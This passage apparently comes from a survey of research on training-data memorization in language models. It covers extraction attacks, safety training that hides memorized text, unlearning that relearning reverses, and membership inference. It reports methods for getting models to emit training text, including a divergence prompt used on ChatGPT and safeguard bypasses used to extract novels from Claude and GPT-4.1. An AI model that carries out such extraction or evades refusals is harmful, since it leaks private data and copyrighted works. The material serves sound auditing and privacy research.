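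A tester also can't work out how much memorized text is left by subtracting the text already found from the model's capacity, because the weights also hold grammar, facts and skills. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this other knowledge leaves far less room for arbitrary facts than the number of parameters suggests. Nasr and colleagues estimated that GPT-Neo 6B used about 10% of its capacity to store text it could write out word for word.

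*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the link between size and knowledge to estimate a commercial model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. Even after calibration on 93 models of known size, the estimates can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Li treats the estimates for models with heavy safety training as minimums, because refusals can hide stored facts.

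## Text that safety training hides but does not remove

A chatbot can refuse to write out a passage it has memorized. More often, it answers the user instead of continuing the text, so a test that relies on continuation misses the memorized text. This is why standard tests in 2023 detected almost no memorization in ChatGPT, even though it had memorized a great deal of text.

### ChatGPT's low score

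Nasr and colleagues first tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, much as they had tested open models. They generated 50 million tokens with several thousand prompts, and only 0.02% of the output was part of a 50-token string that they could find in a large collection of web text. The figure was about 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that completes text instead of chatting.

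ChatGPT therefore seemed about 50 times more private than earlier models. The paper's phrase "any prior model" is too strong, because the rate for OPT 1.3B, a small Meta model, was only 0.031%. OpenAI had derived both of its models from the same base model, so it was odd that one copied so much more than the other.

The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but ChatGPT produced training text 150 times as often as in the first test. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 different memorized examples, including whole poems, paragraphs from novels, a bitcoin address and people's contact details. The longest was over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT produced more than 93% of the examples only once, so by Good and Turing's rule most further examples would also have been new.

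### Checking the output against the web

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers looked for 50-token matches in nine terabytes of web text from four public collections of training text, the same data they had used for GPT-2. A string with no match could still come from training data outside those collections.

A manual Google search of 494 outputs found 150 on the web, while the automatic check against nine terabytes of text found only 70. Some of the difference may come from the manual search accepting slightly altered text, but the automatic check probably still missed around half of the copying. With only 200 gigabytes of web text, it would have found less than a fifth as much.

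Without such a check, it is easy to overlook memorized text even when a model outputs it. Several other people found the same weakness in ChatGPT that summer and saw its strange output, but didn't realize that some of it was training text. Nasr and colleagues didn't realize it at first either.

### Measuring what the standard test missed

The extracted text also gave the researchers a list of passages that a commercial chatbot had certainly memorized, which memorization studies rarely have. They took the 1,000 longest passages, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. This is the standard extraction test with a longer prompt.

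ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly and another 4% with small differences. The test therefore missed more than 92% of the passages, all of which ChatGPT had already written out. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75% of them exactly, and 84% with up to five words wrong, even though they had been extracted from ChatGPT.

This directly measures false negatives, though on an unusual sample. The list contains only the longest passages that one prompt had brought out. The test might have missed an even larger share of weakly memorized passages.

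The success of the Instruct model also suggests that the text came from the original training on raw text, since the two models had memorized the same passages even though their later training probably differed. Later training is usually far shorter, which may be why it changed how ChatGPT responded without erasing much of what the model had stored.

### Testing the base model and the finished product

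Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers should test the base model directly, because safety training can hide memorization from tests. Outsiders couldn't do this for ChatGPT, since OpenAI had not released its base model.

Testing only the base model doesn't show what users can get from the finished product. Any base model trained on the web can produce hate speech, for example, and safety training is partly meant to stop the chatbot from doing so. The researchers therefore recommend testing the base model, the model after safety training, and the whole service with its filters. They also want companies to bring in outside testers. About a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed how much training text it could emit.

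They also borrow a distinction from computer security between a vulnerability, which is an underlying flaw, and an exploit, which is one way of taking advantage of it. Here the unusual prompt was the exploit. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorized a lot of text and that a user could push it out of its trained behaviour. OpenAI could block the prompt with a simple filter, but the text would still be in the weights, and a different prompt might bring it out.

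The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. Their prompt didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, so a developer using it as a routine test would have found no memorized text in those models, whether or not they contained any.

### Four chatbots and one novel

In August and September 2025, after companies had had two more years to improve their safeguards, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from four commercial models. They gave the model a short passage from the start of each book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would do so.

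They used a strict measure of success. A passage counted only if it matched the book nearly word for word for at least 100 words and appeared in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

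GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of the novel, then stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to go on. The 4.0% is a share of the whole book, so every later chapter counts as a failure even though the model did not attempt any of them. The low figure therefore does not show that GPT-4.1 had memorized very little of the novel.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried each chapter separately, starting from its first sentence and retrying after refusals. This recovered more of the book. It also gave the model more of the original text to work from, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the extra passages must already have been in the weights. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

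The results for most other books were much lower, at 10% or less. The main exception was Claude, which also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The low scores are hard to interpret because most of them come from a single run that started at the beginning of the book. Each request builds on the text the model has already produced, so once the model departs from the original, it may never return to it. For instance, GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with its own version of the opening scene, using the same characters, and scored zero. It might still have reproduced later chapters if the researchers had started there.

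Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* amounts to about 3,700 words.

The control was a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. As expected, no model could continue even its opening. But all four models also failed on the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in the Books3 collection. The control makes the successes more convincing, but it doesn't explain failures like this one.

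Ahmed and colleagues call their results a loose lower bound and warn against using them to rank the models. They adjusted the settings for each model separately, and Gemini's settings greatly affected how much of a book could be extracted. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so the results are weak evidence about a typical book.

### Training on one novelist and recalling others

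More training can also bring back text that safety training has hidden. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami, teaching them to turn a summary of a passage into the passage itself. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote its own versions of the scenes and never matched more than 26 consecutive words of any book in the study. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it reproduced 425 consecutive words of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and 467 of *The Hunger Games*.

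Atwood's sentences can't have come from Murakami's novels, so the models must have stored them before the fine-tuning. It is less clear why the fine-tuning helped. It might simply have taught the models a new task, writing a page of fiction from a summary. If so, any set of stories should have worked.

The researchers tested this by training models on 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training, using the same format and an invented author's name. The resulting models reproduced almost no long passages from *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, however, worked about as well as training on Murakami's.

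All three sets of training text gave the models practice at the same task, so practice alone doesn't explain the recall. The main difference is that Woolf's novels are widely available online and were almost certainly in the models' original training data, while the machine-written stories probably were not. When a model trains on passages it has already memorized, it can improve its predictions by drawing on what it stored, and this reliance on stored text could carry over to other memorized books. New stories give the model nothing to recall, so training on them improves only its ability to compose.

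This is good evidence that fine-tuning revived old memorization, but the control has weaknesses. The researchers ran it on only one book. Machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style and difficulty, not just in whether the models had seen them. Human-written novels published after the models were trained would make a better control. The paper's conference abstract and longer version also differ on how strong the result was. The abstract describes extraction after synthetic training as "near-zero", while the longer version reports small gains in coverage.

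The choice of novelist seems to matter little, since the results closely matched those from the Murakami models when the researchers repeated the experiment with five random pairs of training and test authors. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also cites a 2026 finding by Kotha and Liang that mixing original training data into later training revives earlier knowledge, even when the later task is unrelated.

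### How much of the recall is real

As explained earlier, the study's headline measure of coverage counts matching runs of as few as five words, which can easily be coincidences. The results for GPT-4o after the Murakami training show why this matters:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run after | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
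| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |

Coverage rose sharply for all four books, but only the first two have long matches. GPT-4o may have reproduced none of *Beach Read* from memory, even though the book's coverage was more than a third.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks down coverage by run length for all three models. After the Murakami training, average coverage was 48.5%. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, so these longer runs made up just under 3% of the text.

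The researchers defend the shorter matches by comparing the models' output with unrelated books. Average coverage in that comparison was 11.1%, well below 48.5%. But the comparison probably underestimates how many matches arise by chance, because output about one book would not be expected to share names, places or events with another.

The 11.1% is also higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o averaged before fine-tuning, when it worked from summaries of the correct books. Learning to write like a novelist apparently produces more five-word matches even with the wrong novel, so some of the increase in coverage must come from style.

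The researchers also checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. The models therefore probably didn't assemble the long passages from their prompts. They could still have assembled the short matches that way, because the researchers checked only the longest match for each passage.

The long passages are therefore enough to establish the main finding, but not the headline percentages. Runs of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Coincidence can't explain these results, though they are among the most extreme.

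The count also missed some memorization. For several books, including *The Da Vinci Code*, Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a notice that named the book and the location of the match. The measure counts these responses as failures to reproduce the text, but the notices suggest that the model did reproduce it and a filter blocked the output.

Models also often reproduced text from a different part of the book than the one summarized. Such text made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words. Checking only the expected passage would have missed these runs, but the researchers compared each output with the entire book.

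### One model at three stages

Researchers usually can't compare a commercial chatbot's model before and after safety training. Meta released both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* could test memorization of the same books at each stage.

The base model reached 92.0% coverage and reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row. In the version trained to follow instructions, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, which is close to the coverage in other chatbots before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning this version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, even though the fine-tuning text was all in English.

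The five-word measure inflates these percentages too, but it can't explain a run of 2,680 words. The comparison also avoids the problem of undisclosed training, since it began with a base model that had demonstrably memorized the books. An auditor who tested only the instruction-following version would have missed most of the memorized text.

Recall didn't return completely. Safety training may have erased some of the text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring all of it back. The coverage figures are consistent with either explanation.

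### Whether unlearned facts return

Safety training mostly aims to change how a model behaves. Some developers also try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as private details or information about weapons, which is called unlearning. The usual methods train the model until it answers questions on the subject badly, but a model could give bad answers while the facts remain in its weights.

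Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and asked about the others. They chose facts that a model couldn't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If the model recovers facts that weren't in the retraining data, those facts must have survived the unlearning.

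For knowledge from the original training, this light retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The logic is the same as in the Murakami experiment, where training on one set of texts brought back others.

Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more effective when researchers test it on facts they taught the model through fine-tuning. A method that removes those facts may therefore fail on knowledge the model learned during its original training.

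Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain part of the problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model that knew the unwanted material to imitate one that had never learned it. This should be close to ideal unlearning, because the model learns to answer as if it had never known the material. Yet a little retraining brought the knowledge back. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while differing in what their weights contain.

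The researchers had more success when they trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model learned the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, and it was much harder to retrain to recover that knowledge. A variant of this method uses less computation by starting from a partly scrambled copy of the old model. In tests on small language and arithmetic tasks, it could match the robustness of a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% as much computation as that training.

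Leaving the material out from the start also works well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models protected by existing post-training methods resisted for less than a tenth as long.

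A model that never saw the material is also the right control for a relearning test. Any model can learn facts from new training, so recovering them doesn't prove that they were there before. If a model that has been through unlearning relearns them much faster than a similar model that never saw them, it probably still holds some of the old information. If both learn at the same speed, the test has found no sign of that information, though a different kind of retraining might still recover it.

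## Inferring membership when the text does not come out

A newspaper that can't get a chatbot to write out its articles may still want to know whether the developer trained on them. A tester can try to find out through membership inference, which means feeding the model the articles and measuring how well it predicts them.

Researchers studied membership inference before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested commercially trained classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in the training data could reveal that the person had been a patient.

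### Scoring a text by how well the model predicts it

The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text, which is its average surprise per token:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gives every token 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Training on a text lowers its loss, so the tester flags any text with a loss below some threshold.

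A page containing the ten times table has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that page, so researchers have tried to adjust for how predictable a text is. One method subtracts the loss that a second model gives the same text. Another divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, since repetitive text compresses well.

Min-K% averages the surprise over only the least probable tokens in a passage, such as the 20 least probable out of 100. A report on a village flower show may be predictable throughout except for the winner's surname. A model trained on the report might assign that surname a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would, and an average over all the tokens could hide the difference.

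In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five such tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

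On Wikipedia articles, testing for low loss gave an AUC of 0.516 and Min-K% gave 0.517 for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the deduplicated Pile. Subtracting a second model's loss worked best, at 0.579. Across the models trained on deduplicated data, no test reached 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the highest score was 0.717.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models trained on a huge dataset for about one pass, so each text left little trace. The non-members also overlapped heavily with the training data. On average, more than 30% of the 7-grams in an unseen Wikipedia article appeared somewhere in the Pile.

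### What an AUC hides

An AUC averages over every possible threshold, but anyone using the test has to choose one. Suppose a test ranks 10% of non-members above every member, perhaps because they are boilerplate, and ranks the other 90% below every member. Its AUC is 0.9, yet any threshold that catches even one member also flags at least 10% of non-members. A second test might identify one member in ten with certainty and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC is 0.55, but a publisher would probably find it more useful.

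Researchers therefore also report how many members a test catches at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. Even a 1% rate can be too high when members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate texts are members, and the test flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members. It flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so only about 17% of the flagged texts are members. If half the candidates were members, as in many research benchmarks, 95% of the flagged texts would be members. With only 100 members, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%, with the test still catching 20% of members, for about two thirds of the flagged texts to be members.

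### Old articles against new ones

Earlier papers reported AUCs above 0.7 on large language models. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model trained on, so these papers treated texts from before its training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members.

Duan and colleagues tried the same approach with Wikipedia. Their members came from before March 2020 and their new non-members from August 2023 onwards. These are the results for the same 12-billion-parameter model:

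| Test | AUC, non-members from the same period | AUC, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus a second model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model had not changed, so the improvement came from the choice of articles. New articles mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict and easier to recognize as new. Suppose 60% of the newer articles mention a year after 2020 and none of the older ones do. A program that searches for those years would have an AUC of 0.8 without using the model. A rule like this, which looks only at the text, is called a blind baseline. Das, Zhang and Tramèr made the same point about published benchmarks in *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (2024).

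Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they don't claim that dates explain all of the earlier success. But they got a similar effect without changing the period, by keeping only non-members that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data. This raised the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers from 0.512 to 0.792. The tests evidently respond to how much a text resembles the training data in general, as well as to whether the model trained on it.

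Membership inference tests can also miss a text that is almost identical to one in the training data. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in training passages of up to 200 words. At a threshold that would flag 10% of ordinary texts from outside the training data, the low-loss test flagged none of the altered passages, because a single out-of-place token raises the loss. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had found that earlier tests on machine learning models often made the opposite error, flagging close neighbours of training examples as training examples themselves. Either error matters to an author who wants to know whether a model learned from a lightly edited copy of an article.

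Work on commercial models still has the problem of dates, partly because there are few other benchmarks for them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only a model's written output. The test gives the model the start of a text, collects many continuations, and measures how much of the real ending they reproduce. The best version scored 0.64 on a GPT-3.5 model, against 0.55 for an earlier method that also used only output. Both scores come from a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023, and Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in dates may affect the results. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles, which at least keeps the topics the same.

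### How much repetition helps

The Hubble models avoid this problem because chance decided how many times each planted text appeared in the training data, including zero. Wei and colleagues ran four simple tests on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the AUC for low loss and for Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that takes into account the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen:

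| Copies in training | Obscure books: low loss | Obscure books: Min-K%++ | Test questions: low loss | Test questions: Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.0 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0.949 | 1.0 | 0.986 |

The tests perform close to guessing on texts that appeared once and almost perfectly on texts that appeared 64 times. Invented biographies followed the same pattern. Simple membership tests can therefore work very well, but mainly on texts with many copies, which a model is also most likely to write out.

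The more refined test was generally better at up to 16 copies, but it got slightly worse between 64 and 256 copies, while low loss did not. Wei and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The best choice of test depends on how often the text appeared, which a developer would miss by choosing a test on its average score.

### Comparing models with and without the text

A stronger method compares how models behave when they have trained on a text and when they have not. Carlini and others introduced it in 2022 as the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. It works as follows:

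1. Collect a large pool of texts like those in the target model's training data.
2. Train many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a different random half of the pool. About half of the reference models will have trained on any given text.
3. Calculate the loss on that text for every reference model. This gives two groups of losses, one from models that trained on the text and one from models that did not.
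4. Fit a bell curve to each group.
5. Calculate the target model's loss on the text, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\text{loss of the target on } x)}{p_{\text{out}}(\text{loss of the target on } x)}$$

Suppose the losses average 2.90 for models that trained on a text and 3.00 for those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.88, the likelihood ratio is about 16, meaning that this loss is about 16 times as likely for a model that trained on the text as for one that did not. If the standard deviation were 0.20, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the loss would be almost no evidence that the target trained on the text.

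LiRA handles predictable text much better than the simple tests do. The ten times table, for example, has a low loss in both groups, so the curves nearly coincide and the ratio stays close to 1. LiRA compares results for the same text across different models, rather than comparing the text with a matched control on a single model.

### Four thousand models

LiRA takes so much compute that researchers had tried it only on small models and datasets. It was therefore unclear whether simple tests failed on language models because the tests were crude or because there was little to detect. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and were similar in design to GPT-2. For each attack, the researchers drew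 a pool of web texts and assigned half at random to training, so members and non-members did not differ in date or topic.

They first trained models under ordinary conditions, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter and a single pass through the data. LiRA, with 128 reference models, gave these results:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
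| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

The scores do not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly level scores because they increased the training data in proportion to model size. They suggest that small differences between training runs may partly explain the variation. When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

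Repetition again made membership easier to infer. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model after one pass through its data, and 0.744 for a model of the same size after two passes through half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The one-pass score was about 0.1 lower than the score for the model of the same size in the table, probably because of different training settings and ordinary variation between runs.

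Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve. That seems reasonable for models and data like theirs, but a stronger test could exceed it. When they based LiRA on the model's raw output scores instead of its loss, the AUC for one model fell from 0.678 to 0.576. If a worse measurement can make that much difference, a better one might too. The bound also may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger and have some training texts that appear in many copies.

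### Verdicts that change with the random seed

An AUC measures a test's performance over a whole collection, but an author wants to know whether one particular text was in the training data. To see how reliable the answer is for a single text, Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the texts, and attacked every version with the same reference models. A model of that size would normally be trained on much more data, so members were easier to detect than usual.

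The AUC barely changed between versions, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Verdicts on individual texts changed far more. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. A broader group, 39.8% of members, received highly unstable verdicts, with LiRA flagging each text in 28% to 72% of the versions.

Training order is probably one cause. Texts that appear late in training are easier to detect, and the model partly forgets the early ones, as Wei and colleagues also found with Hubble. Changing the seed can move a text from the end of training to the beginning.

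Only about 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts, so the unstable verdicts are mostly for members, which LiRA catches in some versions and misses in others. Failing to flag a text is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not train on it. A flag's value as evidence is more debatable. Hayes and colleagues argue that a coin-flip verdict does not give reliable knowledge even when it is correct, because an equally plausible training run would have reversed it.

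A publisher's article may really have left a trace in the model in question, which came from a single training run. A flag is evidence of this on average, since LiRA flags members more often than non-members. But with only one model to test, the publisher can't tell whether the verdict on its own article would change with a different seed. Even at a strict false-positive rate of 0.1%, 42.2% of the correct flags were for texts with highly unstable verdicts.

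This result supports a recent criticism of the field better than most of the evidence its proponents offer. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, argue that accuracy and AUC are insufficient and call for a standard benchmark with several measures. They point out that an average can look safe while a few rare texts leak a great deal. The main complaint is sound, though Duan and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues already reported results at low false-positive rates. Baidoo and Diboo also misdescribe the LiRA study by Hayes and colleagues as using access to the model's internals and texts collected afterwards. LiRA needs only the model's outputs, and the study divided a single dataset at random. A measure at a low false-positive rate is still an average over many texts, so adding more such measures would not have revealed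 the unstable verdicts.

### Likely members that are hard to extract

Membership inference and extraction might pick out the same texts if both detect memorization. Hayes and colleagues tested this on a 140-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members. Picking at random would have given about 500, because half the candidates were members. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, about 2.4% of the texts selected at the same threshold would have been members.

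They then calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the correct next 50. The highest probability was about 0.0067, so a tester would need about 450 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that continuation. For most of the texts the probability was below about 10⁻⁴⁴, too low for any practical number of attempts to be likely to produce the continuation. They found no correlation between LiRA's results and how easy a text was to extract.

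LiRA measures how much difference training on a particular text made, while extraction depends on how probable the text is after training. Suppose training on a passage raises its probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁴. The passage has become a million times as probable, which amounts to about 20 bits of information about its wording. LiRA could detect that increase if the reference models agreed closely enough, but nobody would ever see the model write the passage.

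The reverse can happen with text that has many near-duplicates, such as the family-history pages that survived the deletion experiment. Reference models would probably predict such a page well whether or not they had trained on it, so LiRA would find almost no difference between the two groups, even though the model could write out the page in full.

So an extraction test and LiRA can disagree about a text without either being wrong. A text may fail an extraction test even though it measurably changed the weights, or fail LiRA even though the model can reproduce it word for word. The disagreement may be smaller in other models. Hayes and colleagues compared only the texts with the highest LiRA scores, in a small model that was trained on its data only once and could reproduce very little of it. In Hubble, both kinds of test detected texts that had many copies in the training data.

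### Whether a membership test can prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference can't give convincing evidence that a commercial model trained on a text. Their argument is about the false-positive rate and applies to future tests as well as existing ones.

To convince a judge, an author has to show that the test would have been unlikely to flag the text if the developer had not trained on it. Measuring this directly means training the same model again without the text, preferably many times. Outsiders don't know the full training data or the training method, and couldn't afford the computation anyway. For the same reasons, they can't run a proper LiRA test, which needs reference models that resemble the target.

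The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen. Besides the problem of dates, this measures the wrong false-positive rate, the one for those texts rather than for the text in dispute. Suppose that models trained without the disputed article would, by chance, predict it very well half the time, but would always predict the comparison articles badly. The comparison articles would give a false-positive rate of zero, while the true rate for the disputed article would be one half.

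Zhang and colleagues consider a better substitute, which is to rank the disputed text among unpublished or later texts that could just as easily have been in its place. If the disputed text is a random draw from the group, its rank has a known probability. Such a group is hard to find after the fact. Some researchers have used scientific papers from the month before and the month after a model's training data ends. These papers are similar enough, but the method can't test anything older. The developer may also have collected papers from that source a year before the official cutoff, in which case the training data includes none of the papers from the month before it.

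These problems matter less when the effect is large. Cooper and others' comparison of two Dan Brown novels has no guaranteed false-positive rate either, but most of its result survived a much stricter threshold. For a membership test with an AUC of 0.55 or 0.6, a small mismatch in the controls could account for the whole result. Developers are better placed than outsiders to address these problems because they know their training data and can retrain smaller versions of the model.

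### Testing a whole collection

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.54 for single texts, about what testing for low loss achieved on Hubble's books with one copy in the training data. If the scores follow bell curves, members and non-members differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is too little to be useful for judging one article. If the publisher instead compares the average scores of 1,000 published articles and 1,000 comparable unpublished ones, the same difference is more than three standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such comparisons.

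Combining texts makes any difference between the groups easier to detect, whether or not training caused it. Maini and others proposed in 2024 that an author could compare published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article is likely to be more polished than its drafts. If polish alone made articles 0.14 standard deviations easier to predict, the publisher would get the same result from a model that had never trained on them.

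They raise a second objection, which would apply even to perfect drafts. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and similar pages, with every excerpt from the novels removed. The model will still assign the real book a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because those pages mention Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require changing the name everywhere on the web, along with everything the books influenced, and training the model again.

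This objection is strongest for famous works. Unpublished drafts of routine council reports would be much better controls, since hardly anyone quotes or discusses the published versions. But the publisher would still have to show that the drafts and final reports didn't differ in other ways.

### Evidence that would hold up

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. The clearest is a canary that the author plants in a text before publishing it, for example in the hidden code of a web page, and later ranks against the other possible strings. If the model did not train on it, every rank is equally likely, so

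$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|R|}$$

where |R| is the number of possible strings and *k* is the lowest rank the author will accept as evidence. If a nine-digit number ranks among the top 1,000 of a billion possibilities, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. The author does not need to know anything about the training data or to train another model. The string does have to be random, and nobody can have copied or discussed it elsewhere, which is why Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it from human readers.

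A canary can still go undetected, as the rarest ones in Smart Compose did, so an author who plants one only once may learn nothing if a test fails to detect it. It is also too late to plant a canary in a text that a developer has already collected.

The second exception is a watermark, which spreads the random signal through the wording. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the publisher uses software that slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect that preference with few false positives even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Publishers would have to let software influence their wording, which seems more plausible for machine-written product descriptions than for a novel.

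The third exception is extraction of a long, distinctive passage with a short or random-looking prompt, on the grounds that a model would almost never produce it otherwise. The objection about Harry Potter applies here too, since a model may have learned a famous passage from quotations on other sites after the developer removed the book itself. Extraction can therefore show that the model learned the wording from somewhere in its training data, but not always that the developer used the author's own copy.

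## Tracing an output or behaviour to its training data

A developer whose chatbot gives a false answer, or complies with a request it should refuse, may want to know which training documents are responsible. Researchers call this problem data attribution. Developers can search the training data for similar text, but a document that resembles an output did not necessarily cause it. To establish the cause, they need to know how the output would change if they retrained the model without that document.

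### Training with and without a document

One retraining would not settle this, because two training runs can differ by chance. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore averaged over many models. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document *x* as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

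Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A(S)* is a model trained on that subset, and *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. The formula is the average *M* for models that trained on *x* minus the average *M* for models that did not.

For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 of the models trained on any given document. If those models correctly predict 70% of the document's tokens on average and the other 300 predict 40%, its counterfactual memorization is 0.3. The same 400 models are reused for every document in the dataset, like the reference models in LiRA.

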